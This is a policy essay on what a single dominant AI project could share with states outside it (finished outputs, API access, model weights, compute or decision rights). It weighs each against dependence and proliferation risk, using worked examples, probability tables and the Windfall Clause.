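# What a monopoly AI project could share with excluded states: outputs, access, weights, compute or decision rights

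## The single AI project, the states outside it and what it could share

In international AI benefit sharing, the countries and companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) pass on gains from it to countries that do not. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) identifies three motives behind calls for it: economic growth in poorer countries, states' wish to steer their own technology, and the foreign-policy aims of the states that lead in AI. Sharing matters more if a single project, national or joint, is the only one able to build the most capable AI, because every other state must then rely on what that project hands over. This could be medicines, a paid connection to the model, a copy of the model, computing power or a vote. Some of these would make a state healthier or richer but leave it just as reliant on the project.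 Others would give it an AI capability of its own, meaning the ability to build, run, change and replace AI systems itself, which would also give it the means to do serious harm.

### From chips and data to products

A modern AI system is built around a model, which is largely a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights set how strongly each unit in an artificial neural network affects the units after it. Software, rather than an engineer, sets the weights during training. It runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors.

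The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages. Developers first gather and clean data, much of it from the internet. Pre-training then gives the model its broad knowledge. It uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so any policy on who may have chips affects this stage most. Post-training refines the model with curated examples and with rewards for good answers, and needs fewer chips and a great deal of human labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The chips and the infrastructure around them are usually called compute, and the most capable models of the day are called the frontier.

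Running a finished model, which specialists call "inference", also takes compute. The amount needed has grown because newer reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before they answer. The developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let customers send requests over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Or it can publish the weights, so that anyone with enough chips can download the model, run it and alter it. Models released this way have open weights. Either way, somebody builds the model into a product with an interface, filters and tools, which people use to get what they want, such as a diagnosis, a drug candidate or a repaired piece of software.

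Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, offers a way round part of this chain. Bengio and colleagues cite work that used as few as 1,000 answers to produce highly capable models, and they note that the method can spread abilities even from models whose weights are secret. Distillation cannot push the frontier forward, since it needs a stronger model to copy, but it means that a project that sells answers also gives buyers some of the ability to produce them.

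The five things a monopoly project could share come from different points along the chain. A compute allotment is a grant of chips or of time on them. It enters at the beginning, though a state can use it just as well at the end, to run a model it already has. Weights exist only after training. Metered access is provided when the model is run. The model stays on the provider's computers, and the provider counts and controls each use. Outputs are the finished goods, services, designs or payments at the end of the chain, shared without the AI that produced them. A decision right is an enforceable entitlement to information, consultation, a vote or a veto. It can apply anywhere along the chain, because the project makes decisions throughout, from what to train to whom to supply.

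Dennis and colleagues use a shorter list (resources, access and financial proceeds) and put APIs and downloadable models together under access. That grouping is too coarse for a state facing a monopoly, because a provider can quickly cut off API access but cannot take back a model that another government has already copied.

### One project, and everyone else

A monopoly project is the only project that can build the most capable AI, and an excluded state is any state with no control over it. The project could belong to one government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a United States government programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It notes that the government would not have to nationalise the AI companies, because if the programme monopolised the necessary compute, that could amount to a ban on frontier training anywhere else.

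The single project could also belong to a group of countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note, sets out a detailed design modelled on Intelsat, the treaty organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and they would ban frontier training outside the project. France, India, Brazil and even China could buy in later. A country that stayed out would be "in good standing" so long as it had attacked no member and had trained no model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations without permission. If it broke those terms, it would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought's reason for sharing with outsiders is largely defensive. Countries that gain from the arrangement have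 less incentive to steal the weights, or to neglect safety in a race to build a rival system.

No monopoly project exists as of December 2026. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes frontier development as the work of several companies that compete within and across borders. Much of the world relies on a few American companies, all subject to US law, for the strongest models, and this reliance is the closest evidence of what a monopoly would mean. Chinese developers publish open-weight models that are some months behind the American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capability, estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

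Because of that lag, present conditions are a limited guide to what a monopoly would be like. A state's fallback is the best AI it could still use if its provider cut it off. Today that is a recent open-weight model, and a newer one will be released soon. If one project had stopped all other frontier training, the fallback would be whatever model was available when the ban began, and it would fall further behind every month.

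Prices and terms would change too. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner, to more people, for less money, and that a lone project would lack this incentive. The project could imitate a market, for instance by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access. But it would be doing so as a matter of policy, which is easier to reverse than competing firms' need to sell to survive. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* allows that a first project might hand power back by publishing its models or giving the weights to political leaders, but that would also be the project's choice.

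### What a mid-sized state would receive

Take a state of fifty million people with good universities, a public health service, some manufacturing and no frontier AI company. Its government wants better medicine, stronger cyber defence and more productive industry.

| Form | Medicine | Cyber defence | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Finished drugs and vaccines, or money to buy them | Software repairs and warnings about flaws the project has found | Machine and material designs; a share of profits |
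| Metered access | Doctors and researchers query the model, within the provider's limits on biology | Analysts send code to the provider's computers for checking | Firms build products on the model and pay for each use |
| Weights | Hospitals run the model at home and adapt it to their own records | Agencies use it on secret systems; a thief who copies it can use it for attack | Firms modify the model without asking, if they have the chips |
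| Compute allotment | Researchers train medical models on national data | Agencies run open-weight models at scale | Local developers train their own models, well short of the frontier |
| Decision right | A voice in which diseases the project works on | Early notice of dangerous abilities; perhaps a veto on some uses | A voice in prices and in who gets access |

Sharing outputs looks most promising in medicine, because a vaccine works the same whoever designed it. Cyber defence is harder, because someone has to search the excluded state's networks for weak points, and if the project does this, it learns where they are. Dennis and colleagues nonetheless see a case for sharing AI with defensive cyber abilities, since attacks spread across borders and the donor benefits too. Their precedent is the American practice of giving satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China's, to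 prevent collisions in orbit.

Forethought's design reserves 10% of the project's equity for countries in good standing, half of it split equally by country and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, a state of fifty million people would hold a little under 0.06%. On profits of $1 trillion a year, that comes to roughly $580 million, or less than $12 per inhabitant. This would pay for a useful health programme but not for a frontier training run every year, even if the state were allowed to do one.

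Weights and compute are each worth much less without the other. A model needs chips to run on, and chips are of little use without data, skilled people and a model or the means to train one. Dennis and colleagues therefore warn that a large grant of any single resource may achieve little. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a joint project that transfers its model to a licensed organisation inside a country, which then sells API access to local users. The project would also sell or transfer its chips after they have trained a frontier model, so a state's allotment might be used hardware. Both offers go to participating states, and an excluded state would have to bargain for them.

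A decision right is vague until someone specifies its force. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) grades how much power a body that decides alone has transferred to a democratic process. At the lowest level, the process only informs the decision-maker. At higher levels it drafts decisions that the decision-maker can veto, then makes binding decisions, and finally controls when and how decisions are made. The scale is about processes such as citizens' assemblies, but it also works for governments. A state that only has a seat at briefings is near the bottom and is still effectively excluded, and it starts to lose that status when it gets a binding vote.

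Under Forethought's terms, the state in the example, if it stayed out but behaved well, would get its share of equity, trade in AI-made products, API access to the models the project chose to open, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. Only members would have influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips. The state might prefer to pool resources with others in its position. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues for such a partnership among "bridge powers" before their dependence deepens. A monopoly that enforced its ban on outside training would rule out such a partnership.

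*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, a claim it treats as separate from any right to a say in governing that technology. A mere opportunity to benefit does not satisfy this claim, so an API that a country's hospitals cannot afford would not be enough, whereas free medicines might largely satisfy it. But the paper's opening case shows the weakness of sharing only outputs. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in seventeenth-century London, invented the obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations. Their patients had safer births, but all other women went without the forceps until a Flemish surgeon published a similar device in the 1720s.

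### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Much of the public argument over sharing AI uses the word "democratise". *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that AI companies meant four things by it. Democratising use makes AI tools cheap and easy for many people to use. Democratising development lets more people help design and build AI. Democratising profits spreads the value that flows to the organisations that control AI. Democratising governance spreads influence over decisions about whether to build a system, who may use it, and how to trade its risks against its benefits.

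Some of the five forms fit this scheme well. Metered access serves use, payments serve profits, and decision rights serve governance. The scheme doesn't fit as well for development, because Seger and colleagues list model sharing and compute access together as ways to broaden it. That makes sense if the aim is to bring in more developers, but weights and compute differ greatly for a government deciding what to give away. Weights cost almost nothing to copy and may spread beyond the parties approved to receive them. Meta limited the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week they were on a public file-sharing network. Compute is scarce, so giving it to one party leaves less for others. If it is given as cloud time, the donor can also reduce or withdraw it.

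Other forms of sharing fit more than one category. Seger and colleagues treat API access as an intermediate grade of model sharing, so metered access counts as sharing development as well as use. Open weights fit nearly every category. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says they spread the capacity to develop, govern and benefit from AI. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) says they also spread profits, since users keep their gains without paying the developer and rival products put pressure on the large laboratories. However, it also notes that outside developers lack the compute and money to compete at the frontier, which is a reason to expect smaller effects in practice.

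Finished goods have no category of their own, but Seger and colleagues supply the best argument for sharing them. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from direct access to an AI tool that discovers drugs, and a malicious user could use it to find toxins. A designated user could therefore run the tool under controls, and the medicines could go to everyone who needs them.

The drug case also illustrates Seger and colleagues' main point, that the four aims can conflict. If the public wants access to a system restricted, democratic governance requires the restriction, which hinders development by outsiders. They hold that governance should take precedence, because wider use, development or profit-sharing is good only insofar as the people it affects would accept it.

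Between states, this raises the question of whose acceptance counts. Suppose the voters of the member countries decide, after careful deliberation, that no one outside should have the weights. The fifty million people in the example live with the consequences but took no part in the decision, so by Seger and colleagues' reasoning the decision lacks some legitimacy. Giving their government a vote would make the decision more legitimate. It might also leave them with less access, since a wider electorate could add restrictions, and their government would then have consented to them. Giving them the weights instead would free them from the project's decisions, but would expose their neighbours to whatever they, or anyone who stole a copy, did with the model.

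## How to measure dependence and proliferation risk

A state considering an offer from a monopoly project has to estimate how badly it would be hurt if the project later withdrew what it had shared. The project and the state's neighbours have to estimate how much danger one more holder of the technology would add. Social scientists have studied dependence since the 1940s and have usable measures for it. The added danger can be estimated with a short probability calculation, but nobody yet knows which numbers to put into it.

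### What makes one party dependent on another

*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces the academic study of economic coercion back to the economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, which examined how Nazi Germany arranged its trade to gain a hold over its neighbours. Hirschman argued that trade can give one country power over another even when both choose it and both gain. If one needs the trade far more than the other, the country that needs it less can threaten to stop. A state could likewise be much better off with shared AI and still be vulnerable to threats to withdraw it.

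*Power-Dependence Relations*, by the sociologist Emerson (1962), gives a general definition of dependence. One party depends more on another the more it wants something the other controls, and less the more easily it can get that thing elsewhere, considering what it would have to give up to do so. The other party's power over it equals this dependence, and is the amount of its resistance the other party could overcome. This power can extend to unrelated subjects. For example, a state that relies on the project for medical AI might face demands about its foreign policy.

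Emerson's scheme gives the weaker party four ways to balance a lopsided relationship. It can want the thing less, find another source, make the stronger party want something from it in return, or join with others so that the stronger party has no alternative to dealing with them. Excluded states might do the last of these if together they made machines or materials that the project needed. Emerson distinguishes all four from adjustment, in which the weaker party changes its values until compliance no longer hurts. A government that adjusted in this way would no longer mind the project's terms but would be just as dependent on it.

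In *Power and Interdependence*, the political scientists Keohane and Nye (2012) distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability by when the harm is measured. Sensitivity is how much an outside change hurts a country before it changes its policies, and vulnerability is how much it still hurts after the country has done what it can. Suppose two countries each import 35% of their oil. One could switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, and the other has none. A price rise hurts both at first, but the second country is more vulnerable.

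An interruption in June 2026 showed that users of American AI were sensitive to losing access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person used its two most advanced models. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses that had built them into their work had to stop mid-task. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. The interruption was too short to show how well foreign users could have managed without the model permanently.

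### The loss from a cutoff

These ideas reduce to a sum that a finance ministry could attempt:

First-year loss from a cutoff = value of access − value of fallback + cost of switching

The value of access is what a year's use of the project's AI is worth to the state, and the value of the fallback is what a year's use of the next-best AI would be worth. Switching costs include new contracts, rewritten software, retraining and lost work. The arithmetic goes further than Emerson's definition, which specified only whether each factor raises or lowers dependence and left the exact relation to observation. *Geoeconomic pressure*, published by SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, uses a similar measure. It defines a dominant country's power over another as the economic loss to the other country's firms if they lost the inputs the dominant country controls.

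Suppose access is worth 100 units a year to a state, its fallback is worth 60, and switching to the fallback causes a one-time loss of 10. After a cutoff, the state loses 50 units in the first year and 40 in each later year. If the fallback is worth 90, the state loses 20 in the first year and 10 in each later year. The yearly loss that remains after switching is vulnerability in Keohane and Nye's sense, while the one-time loss is closer to sensitivity.

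The loss also sets a rough ceiling on what the project could demand. Clayton and colleagues reason that a country gives in when complying costs it less than the threatened loss. The state that stands to lose 50 would accept a demand that costs it 30, but the one that stands to lose 20 would refuse.

A cutoff can do lasting harm if relying on the deal has weakened the state's fallback. Clayton and colleagues argue that the specialisation behind the gains from trade also produces dependence, because countries that import from a dominant supplier do not build up good alternatives at home. If the fallback is still worth 60, a cutoff returns the state to what it would have had without the deal, apart from a one-time loss of 10. If years of reliance have reduced the fallback to 40, the state loses 70 in the first year compared with the deal continuing. In every later year it is 20 worse off than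 if it had never signed, which it must weigh against what it gained while the deal lasted.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that power over a bottleneck depends on inventories and on the time needed to approve suppliers and build capacity, as well as on market share. If the state takes three months to get its fallback running, it receives only 45 of the 60 units in the first year, and its loss rises from 50 to 65. A country can stockpile six months of vaccines to cover such a delay, but it cannot stockpile a model's answers to questions that have not come up yet.

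The loss would also grow if the monopoly had banned outside frontier training, because the fallback would stop improving. If access became worth 150 while the fallback stayed at 60, the first-year loss would double from 50 to 100, even though neither side had changed the terms.

An excluded state probably gains more from moving from no fallback to a modest one than from improving a good one. Clayton and colleagues find that a supplier's power rises steeply as it approaches complete control. A country that controls 95% of an input can dictate terms, but its leverage drops quickly as its share falls to 85%. A medium-sized economy can withstand much of the pressure if an alternative provider has even a tenth of the market. They give the example of Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after 2014. Western financial sanctions then hurt it less than expected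 after 2022. In trade data, they also find that most threats to cut off supplies are weak, because the target can find good substitutes.

The sum should cover everything the provider can withdraw at once. Clayton and colleagues describe how China's Belt and Road deals combine loans, infrastructure and manufactured goods, so that a borrower that defaults risks losing all three. Similarly, a country that broke the terms of Forethought's design would lose all AI-related trade, so the total would include the losses to both its hospitals and its factories.

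### Why heavy use is a poor guide

Keohane and Nye warn against measuring dependence by import figures alone. The United States imported about 85% of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but this did not by itself show that exporters had power over it. One would also have to know how much money and time it would take to switch to substitutes.

The same mistake is possible with AI use. Suppose a civil service sends millions of documents a year through the project's model for translation and summaries. Access to the model is worth 100 to the civil service, but an open-weight model does the job almost as well, at 95, and switching costs 2, so a cutoff would mean a loss of 7. A small cyber-defence agency uses the same model to find flaws in power-station software. Its access is worth 30, but its fallback is worth 5 and switching costs 5, so it would lose 30. The agency's loss is more than four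 times the civil service's, even though it accounts for a tiny part of the country's use.

An index of self-sufficiency can mislead in a similar way. *Sovereign AI* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of four pillars, including data and control over models. The pillars are useful in practice because a government can change them. But if a better foreign model was already free to download, a state that spent heavily on a mediocre national model would raise its score on such an index without reducing its loss from a cutoff.

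The cutoff loss leaves out surveillance, since a provider that handles a state's queries may learn its secrets without threatening to stop service. Woodward and Rogoyski borrow terms from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who call cutting others off from a network the chokepoint effect and watching its traffic the panopticon effect. The cutoff loss also leaves out what the state could do in return. Emerson accounts for this by subtracting one side's dependence from the other's to get a power advantage. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* notes, for example, that Taiwan's leading chip factories depend on foreign equipment, materials and customers. Some of those suppliers' governments could answer a Taiwanese threat with one of their own. Even the difference in dependence is only a starting point for bargaining.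 Keohane and Nye observe that the weaker side is sometimes more willing to suffer, as the United States found when it tried to coerce North Vietnam.

### Lasting grants, continuing supplies and the ability to build

A lasting grant, such as copied weights, a vaccine recipe or chips in a national data centre, stays with the recipient after the relationship ends. A continuing supply, such as API access, cloud time, yearly payments or shipments of doses, ends when the provider stops. Whatever the state keeps after a cutoff counts towards its fallback. If a state uses the project's newest model, worth 100 to it, but already runs its own copy of an earlier one worth 90, a cutoff loses it 10 and leaves it almost nothing to switch.

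Any of the five forms can be a lasting grant or a continuing supply. Outputs include both recipes, which last, and doses, which run out. A compute allotment can be chips on the state's own soil or hours on someone else's chips. Lasting grants also become less useful over time, because chips wear out and a copied model does not improve by itself. A state that receives weights once and counts on getting each new version has a lasting grant of the old model but depends on a continuing supply of new ones.

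A state that is promised permanent supply still depends on the supplier, and states have often declined to accept that dependence. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how Europe, Russia and China responded by spending tens of billions of dollars between them on their own navigation systems, such as Europe's Galileo. They conclude that assurances about a capability that one state controls are never fully credible, even between allies. Clayton and colleagues, by contrast, think a dominant power can persuade others not to build costly alternatives, and gain from doing so, if it binds itself credibly, for instance by submitting to the rules of an international organisation. If Woodward and Rogoyski are right, a state that gives up its national programme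 in return for access loses its best protection against being cut off.

Learning to use an AI system is also different from learning to build one. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states can realistically run models on their own machines, control how they deploy them and govern their own data. Almost none can train frontier models at the leaders' pace, because the cost of doing so multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year and two countries control about 90% of the relevant computing power. Most releases of model weights leave out the training data and training software, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A state that receives the weights can therefore run and alter the model, but it doesn't learn how to build the next one.

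The ability to build models therefore affects the formula only later, by improving the fallback. Two states may lose the same amount in the first year after a cutoff, but five years later the one whose engineers have trained their own models may have a much better fallback, while the other is still running an old copy.

### How a dangerous capability spreads

Proliferation risk is the added chance of serious harm that comes from more actors holding a dangerous capability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes proliferation as powerful dual-use AI becoming available to a wide range of actors, including terrorists and rogue states. It adds that spreading a system with no direct use as a weapon can still be dangerous if the system helps with AI research, because each additional developer makes a coordinated pause harder.

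The recipient government itself could cause some of that harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Many excluded states would fit that description.

A government with good intentions can also add to the risk. If twenty governments hold copies of the weights as well as the project, thieves have twenty-one places to attack instead of one, and they can pick the worst guarded. An official may also pass a copy to an ally or a contractor, who may pass it on again. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that one skilled team can do this and republish the result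 for people who could not have done it themselves. Further training on harmless data also sometimes weakens safeguards, so a hospital that adapted a model to its own records could weaken them without noticing.

Most of these dangers come from sharing the weights. Sharing a finished vaccine doesn't give the recipient the model that designed it. Metered access lets users copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, but the provider can still watch for abuse and shut an account.

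The harm that counts against sharing a model is its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it ran comparisons of this kind, which it published as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Across its tests, gpt-oss did about as well as o3, a closed OpenAI model, and better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight one. The release therefore added little ability beyond what OpenAI already sold, but some beyond what people could already download and alter in private. Because the result depends on the baseline, and evaluators often struggle to agree on one, Zhang warns that such comparisons can mislead.

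Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in risk also add up over repeated releases. If every release raises the yearly chance of a disaster by half a percentage point, no single one looks alarming, but ten of them add five points. How much open-weight models add to the danger from closed ones is still unclear, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

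Under a monopoly, the excluded states' fallback would be the best AI that anyone could get without the project, which would also largely be the baseline for measuring marginal risk. As the project pulled further ahead of that baseline, excluded states would lose more from a cutoff and have more reason to want the weights, but handing them over would also add more risk, so the project would have more reason to refuse.

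### Counting the holders

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the intuitive case for limiting the number of holders: if many people have a tool that can cause a catastrophe, a single one of them may be enough to cause it. The arithmetic is simple. Let p be the chance that one holder causes or allows a disaster in a given year. The chance that it does not is 1 − p. If n holders behave independently, the chance that all of them avoid disaster is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of at least one disaster is

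1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

| Holders | Yearly chance of at least one disaster if p = 1% | If p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 190 | 85.2% | 17.3% |

If each holder independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, going from one holder to twenty raises the annual chance of at least one disaster by about 17 percentage points, from 1% to 18%. Over ten years, the chance with twenty holders is 87%.

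These values of p are illustrative. Zhang argues that developers' safety tests often don't state what attacker they assume, and proposes describing attackers by technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without such a description, there is little basis for choosing between a p of 1% and one of 0.1%, a choice that changes the combined probability for twenty holders from 18% to 2%.

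Holders also differ in how likely they are to cause a disaster, so who receives the weights can matter more than how many do. If nineteen governments each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and a twentieth has a 10% chance, the total risk is about 12%. Without the twentieth, it is just under 2%.

The most doubtful assumption is that the holders' risks are independent. Twenty governments might store the weights with the same security software, so that one flaw exposes all of them. They would also be running the same model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that failures are correlated when many applications are built on a few base models. In the extreme case, where either all twenty holders fail or none does, the chance of any disaster is back to 1%, but it would be twenty failures at once. If half of each holder's risk comes from a shared cause and half from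 its own conduct, the chance of any disaster is about 10%.

That is probably better than 18% for theft, because one stolen copy can spread as far as twenty can. But it may be worse for misuse by governments, since the world might cope with one attack but not with many at once.

Failures can also cause further failures. If each of twenty holders passes the weights to one other party, there are forty holders, and the yearly chance of at least one disaster rises to 33%. A government that sees a neighbour turn the model into a weapon may decide to do the same, which raises p as well as n. Assuming that holders fail independently therefore overstates the chance of at least one disaster when they share a weakness, and understates it when one holder's conduct makes the others more dangerous.

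### The sole holder and the defenders

A single holder looks safest in the table only because the table gives the monopoly project the same p as everyone else. The project's p could be higher. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that as AI automates more of what people do, power may gather in the hands of whoever controls the AI, because a bad actor no longer needs as much help from other people. A monopoly project would also have no rival of equal strength to deter it.

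If p is 1% for each of twenty holders, sharing the weights is safer than a monopoly only if the sole holder's yearly chance of a disastrous abuse is above 18%. If five holders were enough to keep one another in check, that threshold would fall to just under 5%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether extra holders restrain each other or only add places where things can go wrong. The comparison also treats all disasters as equally bad. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship more than a terrible epidemic could accept a higher total chance of disaster to avoid a monopoly.

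Wider access might also lower p by strengthening defence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that in July 2025 found a critical flaw in the SQLite database engine in time for it to be fixed. Until then, only attackers had known about the flaw. They argue that a country whose defenders lack frontier models while its adversaries attack with them is like an under-resourced organisation with outdated systems. Withholding the project's model would not remove this threat, because some adversaries already have capable tools. In July 2026, British and American government testers had Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, attack a simulated company network. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

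Zhang doubts that broad access favours the defence. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while defenders have to cover every way in, and they cannot yet trust AI tools enough to install them in the most sensitive systems. Experts in early polling leaned towards offence having the advantage, at least in the short term. If a single holder has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, better defences would have to cut each holder's chance to about 0.05% for twenty holders to pose no more risk.

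That is a high bar for sharing weights, but defenders may not need them. A state could send its code to the project for checking through metered access, or it could receive finished repairs. Either option would add much less to the number of holders than sharing weights would. The state would still need people to install the repairs, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that AI is already finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

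## Finished goods, services and money

The outputs that a monopoly project could share differ mainly in how much of their value remains after the project stops supplying them. A consumable, such as a course of medicine, can be used only once. A continuing service, such as reading hospital scans or forecasting floods, lasts only as long as the provider keeps it running. Recipients can keep using knowledge they have copied, such as a drug formula, a mathematical proof or a program's source code. Money is the most flexible output, because a government can spend it on goods, services or licences, or on chips and engineers if anyone will sell to it.

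A continuing service resembles metered access, except that the project's staff query the model on the recipient's behalf. A hospital that receives a diagnosis from those staff has received an output. If the hospital's own doctors can query the model, they have metered access and can try uses that nobody at the project thought of.

The Chamberlens sold a service but kept their forceps secret. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast them with Volvo, whose engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959. Volvo filed an open patent, so other manufacturers could use the design without paying royalties, and the belt soon spread around the world. It has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Once a carmaker had copied the design, it could fit the belt without Volvo's help.

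### A dangerous tool and a shared medicine

Seger and colleagues describe a case in which a designated user runs a drug-discovery tool that could also find toxins, and shares only the medicines. A licence could specify who that user is.

Suppose a health ministry in an excluded state asks the designated laboratory for a drug to treat a common local parasite. The laboratory uses the model to generate candidates, discards those that look poisonous, tests the rest and puts the best one through trials. The ministry receives one safe compound. The laboratory keeps the discarded candidates and the model, which could produce thousands more.

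Sharing the finished drug spreads little dangerous capability, because twenty governments could receive it while only one laboratory held the model. The laboratory's staff could still misuse the model, and a government could disguise a harmful request as a medical one, so somebody has to screen both the staff and the requests. The ministry also has to accept the laboratory's priorities, and must wait for its parasite drug if the laboratory would rather work on heart disease.

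A project that develops a new drug could give an excluded state either the pills or the formula. Say the drug is worth 100 units a year to the state and the best older drug is worth 60. If the state has only the pills and deliveries stop, it loses 40 a year once its stocks run out. If it has the formula and a factory that can make the drug at an extra cost of 5 a year, it loses only 5. A state without a factory could still buy from a manufacturer in another country that has the formula and the legal right to use it. But if the project can cancel that right, the state depends on the project almost as much as it did with the pills.

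Sharing the formula adds little danger, since knowing how to make one medicine does not enable anyone to design a poison. But the formula loses value as the parasite becomes resistant, and the ministry then has to ask the laboratory for another drug.

### Outputs that help to build AI

Some outputs would give the recipient part of an AI capability. A chip design, for example, is lasting knowledge, like a drug formula, but far fewer countries could use it. A state with no advanced chip factory would have to send the design abroad, perhaps to a manufacturer under the project's influence. A state that already has a chip industry might lack only the design, and the chips it made could run any model, including a stolen one.

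Training data is harder to judge. The project might write a million worked medical answers in a country's own language, which the country's medical schools could use as a textbook. The country's engineers could also use them for distillation, which means training their own model to imitate the project's. The danger then depends on the subject. Answers about crop diseases would teach a model little that could hurt anyone, while answers about finding flaws in software would teach it to attack systems as well as defend them.

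Code for training a smaller model is most useful to a state that has chips, data and engineers, because it could soon use the code to train a working model. In other states, the code would mainly be useful for teaching programmers. If the project ran the code itself and delivered the trained model, it would be sharing weights rather than code.

A project that wanted to share outputs safely would therefore have to assess what each recipient could do with them, because a file that is harmless in one country could bring another much closer to independence from the project's AI. The project would have most reason to withhold the outputs that would most reduce dependence on its AI.

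### The Windfall Clause

Money avoids most of these problems, at least while the project controls who can buy advanced chips. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any profits too large to earn without a transformative breakthrough in AI. The obligation would work like a progressive income tax, except that the bands would depend on the company's profits as a share of world output. The paper's example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

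| Band of profits, as a share of world output | Rate owed on profits in the band | Owed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing, as profits are only 1.9% of world output |

The company would owe $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits. An equal split among ten billion people would give each person about $49 a year, and a state of fifty million $2.4 billion. The 10% of equity that Forethought's design reserves for outsiders would bring in about the same, $500 billion, if the project paid out all its profits. On profits of $1 trillion, however, the equity would yield $100 billion and the Clause only $7 billion, because the 20% rate applies only to profits above 1% of world output.

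The essay *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects to how little a company would give away if its profits equalled 10% of world output, but it understates the amount. The company would give away 1.81% of world output, which is 18% of its profits, not about 1.81% of its profits as the essay states. The correction does not affect the essay's other objection, that perhaps tens of thousands of employees would still control an unprecedented share of the world economy.

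O'Keefe and colleagues want the money distributed by a body that is effective, accountable, legitimate and acceptable to AI companies, but they leave open which body that would be. Seger and colleagues mention grants to charities, direct investment in infrastructure and transfers to governments, and only the last would give an excluded state money to spend as it chose. The Windfall Trust, an organisation that grew out of the idea, has considered a fund that belongs to all of humanity. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes the fund as paying a basic income to the poorest people first, so people in a middle-income country might wait years for theirs.

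The proposal relies on companies signing early. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that the promise has a present cost of about $650 million for a company that thinks it has a 1% chance of such profits. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Once the windfall is certain, the promise costs a hundred times as much, so an established monopoly would be much harder to persuade than the companies competing today.

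The company would also have a strong reason to break its promise. In a 2020 critique, reproduced in *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike argued that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to avoid paying for one year. That figure is too high under the schedule in the table, because the company would owe about $1.7 trillion if world output were $268 trillion. Even a small part of that would still pay for a very large legal team. Naming a single body to receive the money would help, since that body would have the motive and the means to sue.

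A contract with a government project raises problems that a contract with a company does not. The project might take its gains as military strength or cheap services for its own citizens, and report no profits. It might also refuse to let foreign courts hear claims against it, so excluded states would want some other security, such as votes in the project.

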